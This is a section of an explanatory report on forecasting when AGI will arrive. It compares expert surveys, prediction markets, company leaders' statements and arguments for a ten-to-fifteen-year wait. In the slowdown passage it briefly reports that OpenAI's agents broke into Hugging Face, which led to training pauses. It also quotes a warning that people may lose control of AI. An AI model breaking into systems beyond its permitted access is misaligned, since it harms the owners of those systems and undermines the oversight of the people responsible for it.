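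The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial as a measurement, but it matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which attaches consequences to thresholds. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Cotra, who now works at METR, went further, writing that the company's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" appeared to have been crossed.

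McCandlish promised that within weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of how fast it is progressing. It could narrow the dispute if it reported growth in headcount and experiment compute alongside the test scores, since those figures would show how much of the acceleration rising inputs could explain. Another average of staff estimates of their own productivity would add little.

The scores of Anthropic's released models will provide a test that does not depend on the company's candour. If they keep growing at 1.9 times the old rate, by October 2027 they will reach the level that the old trend would have reached in the summer of 2029. At 1.4 times the old rate, they will reach the old trend's level for the summer of 2028, and at 1.1 times, its level for the end of 2027. The benchmarks may run out of hard questions before then, and Anthropic may keep its best models private. But a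 forecaster who expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 should expect scores to rise visibly above the old trend soon.

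## Reading expert surveys, forecasting crowds and company leaders

The models in the last section depend on many guessed numbers. A forecaster can instead ask informed people for the date itself. This is simpler, but it is often unclear what the answers measure. The published date depends on who answered, how the question was worded and how the answers were combined, and any of these can move it by years or even decades.

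### Who answers the AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts surveys people who have published at leading AI conferences and journals. In 2023 it invited about 20,000 authors from six of these venues, and 15% took part. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods explains that the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", to keep people's feelings about AI risk from affecting who replied. AI Impacts also sent reminders and paid respondents about $50 each.

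A low response rate distorts the result only if the people who reply think differently from those who don't. AI Impacts found one such difference that affects dates. People who took their first degree in Asia replied at 84% of the average rate, and they expected HLMI (machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people) earlier than others did. The published date is therefore probably slightly too late.

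The choice of venues may matter more. Staff at frontier developers were probably under-represented in the 2024 survey because their companies publish less and less at these venues. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies (10%), of which it analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

Leaving people at frontier developers out of a survey could make its forecast date later. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, and found the academics more sceptical of explosive growth than the people at frontier developers. Sarma and colleagues warn that surveys of AI researchers may be biased in the other direction, by over-representing people who are optimistic about the field's potential. Nobody has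 measured which effect is larger.

| When researchers answered | Number analysed | Median date for HLMI | Forecast horizon | Median date for automating every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 years | 2136 |
| Summer 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 37 years | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 years | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 years | 2098 |

(Portfolio gives 2059 for the 2022 survey. The 2060 in the table comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.)

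The 13-year drop between 2022 and 2023 came just after the launch of ChatGPT. Both surveys also asked about 32 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry, and those dates moved only one year earlier on average. They had less room to move because respondents already expected most of the tasks within ten years. But of the 18 tasks that AI Impacts had also asked about in 2016, the dates for 15 moved later by 2023, while the date for doing every task moved 14 years earlier. This suggests that researchers' dates for HLMI come more from a general impression of the field than from reasoning about particular abilities.

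In 2023, AI Impacts also asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they started working in it. Extending that pace gave a median of 19 years to go. This result is more reassuring because it is not far from the 24 years that researchers gave when asked directly about HLMI.

Survey results can also differ because people changed their minds or because different people replied. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey that separated the two causes. People who had also answered in 2016 moved their combined date from 2062 to 2076. Researchers contacted for the first time gave a median date of 2060, almost the same as the 2016 respondents had given, which on its own would have suggested that opinion was stable.

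The 2024 answers were more than 18 months old when AI Impacts published them, in September 2026 according to Portfolio. The median date had become five years earlier in the fourteen months between the last two surveys. If it had kept moving at that rate, a survey in December 2026 would give about 2033. This only illustrates how quickly such a figure can go out of date, since the same median moved by just one year between 2016 and 2022.

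### Asking for years or for probabilities

Researchers asked to name years expect HLMI sooner than those asked to give probabilities. The gap was 17 years in both Grace (2022) and the 2023 survey. The expected waits were 29 and 46 years in Grace (2022), and both were 12 years shorter in 2023. These surveys are therefore better evidence of how opinion is changing than of when HLMI will arrive.

The conflict is clearer in the individual answers. The typical researcher asked for a year put the 50% chance 20 years away, while the typical researcher asked for probabilities gave a 30% chance within 20 years and a 50% chance only within 40. AI Impacts assigned people to the two forms of the question at random, so the groups can't have differed much in what they believed beforehand. Many of the researchers probably had no particular date in mind before they were asked.

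### Turning thousands of answers into one date

AI Impacts gets its median date in four steps:

1. Each researcher gives three pairs of a year and a probability, such as "10% by 2030, 50% by 2045, 90% by 2080".
2. The analysts fit a gamma distribution to the three pairs. This is a lopsided curve that supplies a probability for every other year.
3. For each year, they take the average of all the researchers' probabilities.
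4. The median date is the year in which that average reaches 50%.

Tom Adamczewski tested these steps on the 2023 answers in his reanalysis for AI Impacts. The curve fitting in step 2 looks like the weakest part, but the combined result barely changed when he used curves that matched all three answers exactly. A gamma distribution has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't pass through three points. One researcher gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve turned this into 99.98%.

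The choice of average in step 3 greatly changes the shape of the result. Suppose three researchers give HLMI a 90%, 10% and 5% chance of arriving by 2040. The mean is 35% and the median is 10%. If they give 100%, 95% and 20% for 2100, the mean is 72% and the median is 95%. Compared with the mean, the median makes early arrival look less likely and eventual arrival more likely. Adamczewski found this pattern for every milestone he tested.

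Neither method is clearly right. A confident minority can pull up the mean chance of early arrival, while the median doesn't reflect how far that minority is from everyone else. The mean is also barely affected by differences between small probabilities. Averaging 10% with 1% gives 5.5%, and averaging 10% with 0.1% gives 5.05%, even though the second low forecast is a tenth of the first. The geometric mean of the odds reflects that difference, giving about 3.2% and 1.0%, but it fails when anyone answers 0% or 100%, as many researchers did.

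Averaging the years instead of the probabilities would be much worse. When asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of automating every occupation, the typical researcher said 70. A few people gave such enormous numbers that the mean was about 784,000 years.

Adamczewski also merged the questions about tasks and occupations, on the grounds that they describe nearly the same event.

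| Questions used, 2023 survey | Method of combining | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every task (HLMI) | Mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Every occupation | Mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both, with equal weight | Median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(The original paper has 2116 instead of 2110 for occupations.) The same set of answers can therefore support a headline date of 2047 or 2073. Adamczewski is moderately confident that merging the questions is an improvement, but has very little confidence that the median is better than the mean. He recommends quoting two points on the curve instead of one, so that readers see how uncertain the date is.

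The researchers also disagreed widely. On the merged question, a quarter of them gave less than a 1% chance by 2048 and another quarter gave more than 60%, so "researchers expect it in 2047" describes hardly any of them.

### A panel that answers again and again

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which questions AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists every month. LEAP puts the same questions to members of the public and to superforecasters, people who have proved accurate in forecasting tournaments. Because many people answer repeatedly, the institute can see when individuals change their minds.

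Experts and superforecasters have only slightly raised their estimates of how important AI will be by 2040. A group of 264 of them gave ratings in summer 2025 and again in the survey's eighth round, in April and May 2026, on a scale where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

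The two groups also agree closely about AGI. Superforecasters and experts both gave an 80% chance that the panel would recognise AGI before 2100. If it does, the superforecasters' median year was 2047 and the experts' was 2050. This agreement makes it less likely that the experts' date only reflects enthusiasm for their own field. But the two forecasts aren't fully independent, since superforecasters presumably read what experts write.

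Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. Gathering more opinions would make the average more precise, but it would not make any individual expert more certain.

The panel's forecasts of METR's task time horizon show how much its long-range dates assume progress will slow. At the start of the eighth round, the best AI system had an 80% task time horizon of 1.5 hours. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, doubling about every seven months. At that pace, it would reach eight hours around September 2027. But when the institute asked directly when it would reach eight hours, the median expert said 2030, the superforecasters said 2028 and the public said 2037.

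So the experts either expected progress to slow sharply after 2026 or gave less thought to the later date. Their forecast for the end of 2026 soon looked too cautious. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, close to what the panel expected by December. Naam's later chart shows about four hours for the same model. Anyone who thinks the measured trend will continue has a specific reason to expect AGI earlier than the panel does.

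A quick poll can give a very different impression of what researchers think. Playtech reports that in the October 2026 Cybernews survey, 22.3% thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% expected it in three to five years. Together, 66% thought AGI either existed already or would arrive within five years. The survey used an easier definition than LEAP's and a much smaller sample, and it accepted anyone who had contributed to an AI paper, even one that had not been peer reviewed.

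The 66% is also a share of respondents, not a probability. In the same poll, 52.4% said AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough. Since the two shares add up to more than 100%, at least 18% must hold both views.

### Crowds and bets

Metaculus accepts forecasts from anyone who registers. For a question about a date, each user assigns probabilities across the possible dates and can revise them at any time. The site averages users' latest forecasts, giving more weight to recent ones. AI Impacts combines its survey answers in a similar way, but the Metaculus average can change daily instead of once every year or two.

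However, the site's users are self-selected, and they can see the current average before they answer. Many also read the same commentators, so a thousand forecasts may contain far fewer than a thousand independent judgements. Users compete for points and reputation, which are weak incentives to think carefully about a question that may take decades to settle.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* records a Metaculus median date of 2039 in 2023 and 2031 in 2025. By February 2026 the median was 2033. The two-year shift may only be fluctuation, because another reading from 2025 was also 2033.

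Samotsvety instead relies on a few forecasters with good records, so one or two outlying forecasts can shift its average a lot. Two late dates out of eight raised the average to 2041, and the median would have been two to seven years earlier.

Betting markets combine opinions differently. Traders buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, and people read the price as a probability. If a contract costs 20 cents and a well-informed trader thinks the event has a 50% chance, the trader expects to profit by buying it, and the purchase pushes the price up.

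This mechanism works much less well over ten years because the money is tied up for so long. Suppose a contract pays $1 at the end of 2036 if AGI exists by then, and a trader who gives this a 50% chance can safely earn 4% a year elsewhere. A dollar paid in ten years is worth about 68 cents today, so the contract is worth 34 cents to the trader. The opposite contract, which pays if AGI does not exist, is also worth 34 cents. If the first contract's price is between 34 and 66 cents, this trader has no reason to buy either. For a bet that settles in one year, the range is only 48 to 52 cents.

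A market can therefore stay at 35% or 65% for a long time, because someone who believes the probability is 50% has no reason to correct it. An exchange that pays interest on stakes reduces this problem, but it still has to survive for ten years, and both sides have to accept somebody's ruling on whether AGI exists. Transformative AI might also change what a dollar is worth, or cause a catastrophe in which nobody collects. Traders can also profit by guessing how opinion will move next month and selling before the question is settled. Manifold uses play money, so traders don't lose interest on their stakes, but they have less reason to be careful.

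### Company leaders as forecasters

The heads of frontier developers rarely give probabilities, but their remarks often get more attention than any survey. The calendar years in the table come from simple arithmetic on their statements.

| Who | When | What he forecast | Calendar years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | September 2024 | Superintelligence, possibly in "a few thousand days" | 2030 to 2038, if "a few" means two to five |
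| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | January 2025 | AI better than almost all people at almost all tasks, in two to three years | Early 2027 to early 2028 |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | December 2025 | AGI in five to ten years | End of 2030 to end of 2035 |
| Hassabis | Earlier in 2026 | AGI in three to five years | 2029 to 2031 |
| Hassabis | October 2026 | AGI in two to three years | Late 2028 to late 2029 |

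The figures for Amodei and the last two for Hassabis come from Free Press Journal (2026), which took Hassabis's from the *Wall Street Journal* profile. It adds that other outlets give different earlier figures for Hassabis, including longer timelines from February 2026, so it is uncertain exactly how his forecast changed between December and October.

The overall change is still large, with the near end of Hassabis's range moving about two years earlier in ten months and the far end about six. His definition of AGI remains demanding, since it requires the full range of human cognitive abilities. As a test, he has proposed training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915.

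Hassabis described his own revisions as "updating nearer and nearer". A forecaster who expects to move a date earlier should do so now, so a run of changes in one direction usually means either that the evidence repeatedly surprised the forecaster or that the forecasts lagged behind it. The same applies to the AI Impacts respondents, whose date has moved earlier in every survey since 2016.

Company leaders' forecasts deserve some extra weight because leaders see models months before anyone else does. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had nearly doubled in speed depended partly on models that the public could not use. Early access helps most with forecasting the next year or two. It helps less with predicting when AGI will arrive, because that also depends on obstacles that no company has reached yet.

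Company leaders also have a commercial incentive to predict AGI soon, because a company that is about to build it can raise money and hire people more easily than one that expects to need twenty years. Murphy and colleagues found that the vast majority of LEAP's forecasts fall far short of what the leaders of AI companies warn is imminent.

But some incentives discourage early dates. An early date gives governments a reason to regulate soon, and Hassabis argued in the same profile that "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation." METR also found that Anthropic's public risk report understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. And the AI Futures Project, which has no AI model to sell, forecasts a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, so salesmanship can't fully explain early forecasts.

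Selection is harder to rule out. People who believe AGI is close are more likely to start or join a company trying to build it, so its leaders and staff may be sincere but unrepresentative. Field and colleagues found a split between academics and staff at frontier developers. Selection, private knowledge or financial interest could explain it, and interviews alone can't separate the three.

FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* plots median dates for Amodei, Hassabis, Metaculus and several independent forecasters on one chart. This makes changes over time easy to follow, but it can make a remark look more exact than it was. Someone who says "two to three years" could mean a 50% or a 90% chance. It is reasonable to take such statements seriously as hints about the next generation of models, but to give little weight to the precise year for AGI.

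### Reading a published forecast

The forecast in Astral Codex Ten's blog post *My AI Opinions* is a useful example because it includes most of what a reader needs.

1. Find the event. The post defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, which is a claim about capability. It gives a separate forecast for when AI will actually do those jobs.
2. Find the day on which people answered, which may be long before publication.
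3. Find out who answered, who is missing and what they gain from an early or a late date. Here it is one person, so there is no averaging to check.
4. Look for at least two points of the spread. The post gives a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045.
5. Put back any "if", such as LEAP's assumption that AGI arrives before 2100.
6. If somebody combined several people's answers, find out how, and whether another method would change the date.
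7. Work out the chance for the period in question. A straight line between the post's last two points gives about 55% before 2037, 11% from 2037 to 2041, and 34% for later or never.

The table does the same for other forecasts in this section. Its figures are rough because they are based on a straight-line rise in probability between the published points, starting from zero on the day of the survey where there is no earlier point. The forecasts are still about different events.

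| Forecast | Before 2037 | 2037–2041 | Later or never |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts 2023, every task, mean | 29% | 9% | 61% |
| AI Impacts 2023, tasks and occupations, median | 10% | 4% | 86% |
| LEAP experts, 2026, with the "if" put back | 16% | 8% | 76% |
| Samotsvety, 2023 | 37% | 13% | 50% |
| Astral Codex Ten | 55% | 11% | 34% |

The older forecasts gave some probability to years that have now passed. If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2026, removing those years lowers Samotsvety's chance of AGI before 2037 to about 30% and raises its chance for 2037 to 2041 to about 15%. That 15% is the highest figure among these forecasts for the ten-to-fifteen-year window, which includes Samotsvety's median date of 2041.

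## Testing the reasons given for ten to fifteen years

None of the forecasts in the last section gives the ten-to-fifteen-year window much probability, but some well-informed people put their median date there. In the podcast *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a median date of 2040 for full automation, fourteen years after the podcast came out. Even he sees a 10–20% chance that, within three years, AI will improve its own software so quickly that it makes years of progress in months.

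People who expect AGI in ten to fifteen years tend to argue that AI still lacks essential abilities, that money and chips will run short, or that companies and governments will slow development on purpose. Critics suspect that the number is just a comfortable one to give. (Some people also point to slow adoption, but that delays AI's effects, not AGI itself.)

### Missing abilities

In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who used to lead Tesla's self-driving work, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AGI was about a decade away. He said that AI agents could not keep learning from experience or use a computer well, and that working through such problems would take about ten years. He based this partly on his experience with self-driving cars. Around 2014 a friend at Waymo had given him an almost perfect ride, yet a decade later driverless taxis ran in only a few cities.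 Karpathy said this was because a demonstration may work only 90% of the time, and raising that to 99% takes about as much work as reaching 90% did, as does going from 99% to 99.9% and each similar step after that.

METR's success curve fits this rule well. If its steepness is 1, raising the success rate on a given task from 90% to 99% requires a time horizon eleven times as long, and reaching 99.9% requires another tenfold increase. If the time horizon doubles at a steady rate, each additional nine therefore takes about the same time. The table applies this to week-long tasks, assuming that GPT-6 Astra completed half of them in September 2026, as third-hand reports suggest.

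| Success rate on week-long tasks | Doublings needed | If each takes 4 months | 7 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.2 | October 2027 | Mid-2028 | Late 2029 |
| 99% | 6.6 | Late 2028 | Mid-2030 | Spring 2033 |
| 99.9% | 10 | Early 2030 | Mid-2032 | Late 2036 |

The rule gives a decade only if the work needs 99.9% success and each doubling takes a year, about three times as long as recent doublings on METR's tasks. A flatter curve would lengthen every wait. OpenAI's October results on its own work fit a steepness of about 0.65, which would move the mid-2032 date to 2035. The best evidence against Karpathy's argument would be a task time horizon at 95% or 99% success that grows as fast as the one at 50%.

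The rule is also a reason to distrust estimates of progress given as percentages. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* quotes Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as saying in 2026 that he was "70 to 80% there", but the remaining 20 to 30% could easily take longer than everything before it.

Karpathy changed his mind about agents within weeks. In October he said that "they just don't work", according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*. In November he wrote about 80% of his code by hand, and by December he left about 80% to agents. He still complained that they built on wrong assumptions without checking, rarely asked for clarification, and wrote 1,000 lines where 100 would do. He also thought they still needed human judgement and taste, according to The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually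 work*.

By October 2026 he thought agents could finish in weeks what had taken some of the industry's most experienced people years, according to Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents*. He also said that most professionals still saw only a modest benefit. He gave no new date for AGI in these later statements. But anyone who quotes his "decade" should add that he gave it when he thought agents didn't work, and that he dropped that view about two months later.

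Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who left Meta in November 2025 to found the start-up AMI, has not changed his mind. He considers language models a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence, and repeated this in July 2026, as Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports. His evidence includes a calculation, which 杨 (2026), in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*, sets out:

1. A large language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), which is nearly all the public text on the internet.
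2. At about three bytes each, that comes to 60 to 90 terabytes, or roughly 100.
3. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about two megabytes a second. That comes to about 115 terabytes.

LeCun concludes that training on text alone can never produce human-level AI. His calculation does not establish this, because it shows that the model and the child receive about the same amount of data. People born blind also reach human-level intelligence without any of the visual data. Developers can also train models on data other than text, and LeCun estimates in Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence* that people upload as much data to YouTube in about half an hour as the model or the child receives.

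LeCun's better argument is that current models learn by a method that suits language better than video. They learn by predicting the next piece of data, which works for language because there is a limited set of words to choose from. Video is continuous and full of unpredictable detail, so he thinks a system should instead learn a "world model", a simplified internal picture that it can use to predict the results of its actions. He points out that no robot can yet do what a cat can.

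Nobody has settled this dispute, but LeCun's record of predicting specific limits of language models is poor. In 2022 he said that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within a year, GPT-4 correctly answered a question about this. The News' *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* reports that he now accepts that language models write code very well, and that AMI has raised $1.03 billion and given no date for its first world model.

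Erdil expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots to fold laundry at about human speed. If systems built around language models did both, that would count against LeCun, because it would be hard to argue that they have no useful grasp of the physical world.

Many researchers share LeCun's doubts. A commenter on Helen Toner's blog cites a 2025 survey in which 76% of AI researchers did not believe that current approaches would achieve AGI, and argues that this implies a long wait. That follows only if new approaches take a long time to find. The survey also predates the improvement in agents that impressed Karpathy.

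Demis Hassabis is a useful test case because he has listed what AI still lacks and has also changed his forecast. Marcus's *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* records that in January 2026 he expected AGI in five to ten years. His reasons were that no system could invent a theory like general relativity or a new genre of art, and that robots were far behind people. In April he named continual learning, memory, reasoning and consistency as unsolved, according to Tom's Guide. By October he expected AGI in two to three years.

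| Gap | Progress in 2026 | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency on long tasks | OpenAI's agents went from 13% to 35% success on 4–8 hour tasks in seven months | They still fail at about two in three |
| Memory | Astra scored 99.9% instead of 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 when the harness kept more from move to move | The games are short compared with a job that lasts months |
| Continual learning | Kokotajlo expects automated research to solve this kind of problem quickly | Models don't automatically update their knowledge after training |
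| Invention | OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts | Mathematicians are still checking them |
| Physical skill | Erdil expects robots to do simple household tasks in 2027 | Laundry is far easier than the sport and craft that Hassabis has in mind |

Memory and consistency have clearly improved, while continual learning shows the least progress. On invention, Zvi, a blogger who follows AI week by week, mentions an OpenAI mathematics paper that may build new theory rather than solve an existing problem. Others dispute this because they think the paper should have cited earlier work.

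Marcus agrees with Hassabis's January reasons and expects no AGI this decade. Most of the gaps are still open, so it is fair to ask what happened between January and October to justify the change. Hassabis has also acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments and the public take AI more seriously.

Turning a list of gaps into a date requires an estimate of how quickly researchers will close them. Suppose AGI needs three more abilities, and researchers have the same independent chance, *p*, of achieving each one in a given year. The chance that they have all three after *T* years is (1 − (1 − *p*)ᵀ)³. This reaches 50% after about fifteen years if *p* is 10%, after ten years if it is 15%, and after four and a half if it is 30%. So someone who believes there are three gaps and forecasts "ten to fifteen years" is assuming a 10–15% chance of closing each gap in any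 year. At those rates, researchers have only a 2–6% chance of closing all three by the end of 2029, so doing so would be strong evidence against the argument.

### Shortages of money, power and data

AI's recent progress has depended on inputs that have grown much faster than the economy. In March 2025 Benjamin Todd argued that developers could sustain that growth until at least 2028, but not much beyond 2030. He concluded that either AGI would arrive by about 2030 or progress would probably slow a lot.

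Cost shows the limit most clearly. If training compute grows fourfold a year and chips give 35% more computing per dollar each year, the cost of the largest training run nearly triples every year. Dario Amodei has projected about $10 billion for a model of the size Todd expected around 2028. At that growth rate, a training run in 2032 would cost nearly $800 billion, more than the annual GDP of most countries.

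Electricity and chips set limits at about the same time. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that a developer could probably train a model with 2 × 10²⁹ operations by 2030, about ten thousand times as many as GPT-4 took. It expected power and the supply of chips, including their high-speed memory, to be the tightest limits. In September 2026 it put the largest working AI data centre at about 0.95 gigawatts. If power use tripled every year, the largest site would need more than 25 gigawatts by late 2029.

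A commenter on *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since* now considers training systems of 20 to 50 gigawatts more likely in 2030 to 2035 than he did before, because an AI company might earn around $1 trillion a year before AGI exists. That revenue would pay for several more years of growth, but suppliers would need steady orders well in advance to build enough equipment.

Data is also a limit, because developers already train on nearly all public text, according to LeCun. They partly avoid this limit by training models on solutions that earlier models produced and a computer confirmed were correct, though this works better for mathematics and code than for other work.

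The philosopher Toby Ord thinks this newer kind of training will soon become too expensive. He argued in 2025 that if developers can get an improvement by multiplying the compute a model uses to think, they have to multiply the compute for training by trial and reward by the square of that number to get the same improvement. A gain that takes 100 times as much thinking would therefore take 10,000 times as much training. He expects progress to slow noticeably from 2027.

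There was no sign of a slowdown in 2026. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that all the drivers of progress he had listed were still working: larger base models, training to reason, longer thinking, and software that lets models act as agents. His own forecasts for the end of 2026 had been too slow. This counts against an early slowdown but is little guide to the 2030s, when the costs become enormous.

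If Todd is right about the inputs, the yearly chance of AGI is highest before about 2030 and then falls. Suppose each tenfold increase in effective compute gives a 10% chance of AGI, if it hasn't arrived already. Effective compute grows twelvefold a year, but in the second column of the table it only doubles each year after 2030.

| | Growth continues | Growth slows after 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of AGI up to 2030 | 11% | 11% |
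| Yearly chance after 2030 | 11% | 3% |
| AGI before 2037 | 68% | 48% |
| AGI from 2037 to 2041 | 14% | 8% |
| Later or never | 18% | 45% |
| Median date | Early 2033 | Mid-2038 |

The 10% is an assumption, so the pattern matters more than the dates. The slowdown moves the median date into the ten-to-fifteen-year window, but also makes AGI less likely to arrive in that window. Someone with these beliefs could honestly answer "about twelve years" while expecting AGI either well before then or well after. If 2031 began without AGI, the same model's median date would jump to near the end of 2052.

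The main objection is that AI might improve its own software without needing more chips. Erdil calls this a "software-only singularity" and says it is his main disagreement with Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo thinks it will more likely than not happen within a few years. He expects that once AI does the research, weaknesses such as needing too much data will disappear. In terms of the feedback loop described earlier, he thinks each doubling of research produces more than one doubling of efficiency, but Erdil thinks the evidence for this is too weak.

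Growth in the largest training runs should show whether a shortage of inputs will slow progress. If that growth falls well below fourfold a year while test scores keep rising at the old pace, software improvements are compensating and the shortage argument is wrong. If training growth and score gains slow together around 2030, the long forecasts will seem much more plausible.

### A deliberate slowdown

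OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work for safety reasons in 2026. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, the company paused part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. In September OpenAI paused training of its latest models after further incidents, and Reuters relayed a report that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic announced at the end of August that it had paused its riskier training for several weeks.

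These pauses were short. By early December Zvi was reviewing GPT-6.2 Astra as OpenAI's newest model. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast as before over a year that included the company's pause.

Amodei wants something more lasting. His September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to accept evaluators too. A second essay, which Zvi summarises, lists five things AI legislation should include.

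Companies can agree on a pace only if they can measure it. OpenAI has suggested using the perplexity of its base models, a measure of how badly they predict text before any further training. A fall in perplexity would show that models were improving, regardless of what the companies said about them.

Powerful people oppose slowing AI development. Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, and President Trump promised never to "stifle" AI. Erdil objects instead that it is too early to pause. But he and Kokotajlo agree that the United States should stop antagonising China if it may one day need a global treaty on AI.

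Only a drastic slowdown would produce a date in the ten-to-fifteen-year window. If the task time horizon was 40 hours in September 2026 and doubles every four months, it reaches 2,000 hours in August 2028. Halving the pace delays that only to mid-2030. Delaying it to between 2037 and 2041 would require each doubling to take 22 to 32 months, which is between a fifth and an eighth of the original pace. CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports* describes Amodei's proposal as slowing the release of frontier models without pausing it, which is far milder.

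A complete stop might also delay AGI by less time than the stop lasts. During a five-year ban on large training runs, chips would probably keep improving and academics would keep publishing ideas, so developers could make up some of the lost time afterwards.

The possibility of a slowdown matters most when comparing conditional and unconditional forecasts. Kokotajlo told Patel that people would probably lose control of AI within a couple of years "unless we substantially slow down the AI companies". Reporting this as an unconditional forecast leaves out the action Kokotajlo wants people to take.

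To turn a forecast that assumes no slowdown into an unconditional one, a forecaster needs to estimate the probability of a slowdown. Suppose AGI has a 90% chance of arriving before 2037 if nobody slows development, and a 10% chance if governments strictly enforce a slowdown. If the slowdown has a 20% chance of happening, the unconditional chance of AGI before 2037 is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10%, or 74%. It falls to 50% only if the slowdown has a 50% chance of happening. Two people who agree about the technology can therefore give dates many years apart because only one expects governments to slow development.

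A binding limit on training, with inspections, that covered both the United States and China would be evidence for long forecasts that depend on a deliberate slowdown. Another few years of short voluntary pauses would be evidence against them.

### A comfortable number

People may also say "ten to fifteen years" out of habit. A breakthrough that soon is interesting and falls within most speakers' careers, but nobody will check the forecast for years. Early AI researchers made confident forecasts over similar periods. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39 years for one to beat the champion in a match. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Two years later Marvin Minsky expected researchers to largely solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence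 "within a generation".

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tested this suspicion on 95 predictions made since the 1950s, reducing each to a single median date. Experts and non-experts alike most often predicted that AI was 15 to 25 years away. Armstrong and Sotala also tested whether people tend to predict that AI will arrive just before their own deaths, and found no evidence that they do.

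Armstrong and Sotala's best-known conclusion was that experts' forecasts look the same as non-experts' forecasts and past failed forecasts. The comparison with non-experts was a mistake. AI Impacts' *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* explains that the groups compared were "pretty random", because one combined experts who gave no reasons with non-experts who relied on experts. When AI Impacts plotted AI researchers, AGI researchers, futurists and others separately, the groups looked fairly different. Armstrong supplied a new analysis for AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, so he evidently accepted the correction.

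The comparison with past failures also needs care. A forecast can only have failed if its date has passed, so short forecasts are overrepresented among the failures. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* avoids this problem by comparing all forecasts made before 2000 with all those made after it. Both groups centre on about twenty years ahead. AI Impacts counts this similarity as some evidence against current methods, if the earlier methods were bad.

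There is less support for the idea that people choose dates within their own careers. If they did, older forecasters would give nearer dates, but AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* finds almost no relationship between age and the predicted wait (a correlation of −0.017). It also finds that people who volunteer a forecast in public give earlier dates than similar people who answer surveys, so some of the clustering may come from who chooses to make public forecasts.

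A forecast of 15 to 25 years isn't wrong just because it is common. Someone who gave that range in 2012 was predicting AI between 2027 and 2037, which many forecasters now consider reasonable. The study also doesn't directly support suspicion of "ten to fifteen years", because the wait it found most common was longer.

Habit is easier to detect in forecasters who have given more than one date. If someone always says "fifteen years", the predicted date moves one year later each year. A forecaster who has a particular year in mind keeps the same date, and one who finds that progress is faster than expected will move it earlier.

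| Forecaster | Earlier forecast | Later forecast | Movement of the date for each year that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | 2025, stated in 2020 | 2029, stated in 2022 | About 2 years later |
| Shane Legg | 2028, stated in 2011 | 2028, stated in 2026 | None |
| AI Impacts surveys | 2061, stated in 2016 | 2042, stated in 2024 | About 2 years earlier |
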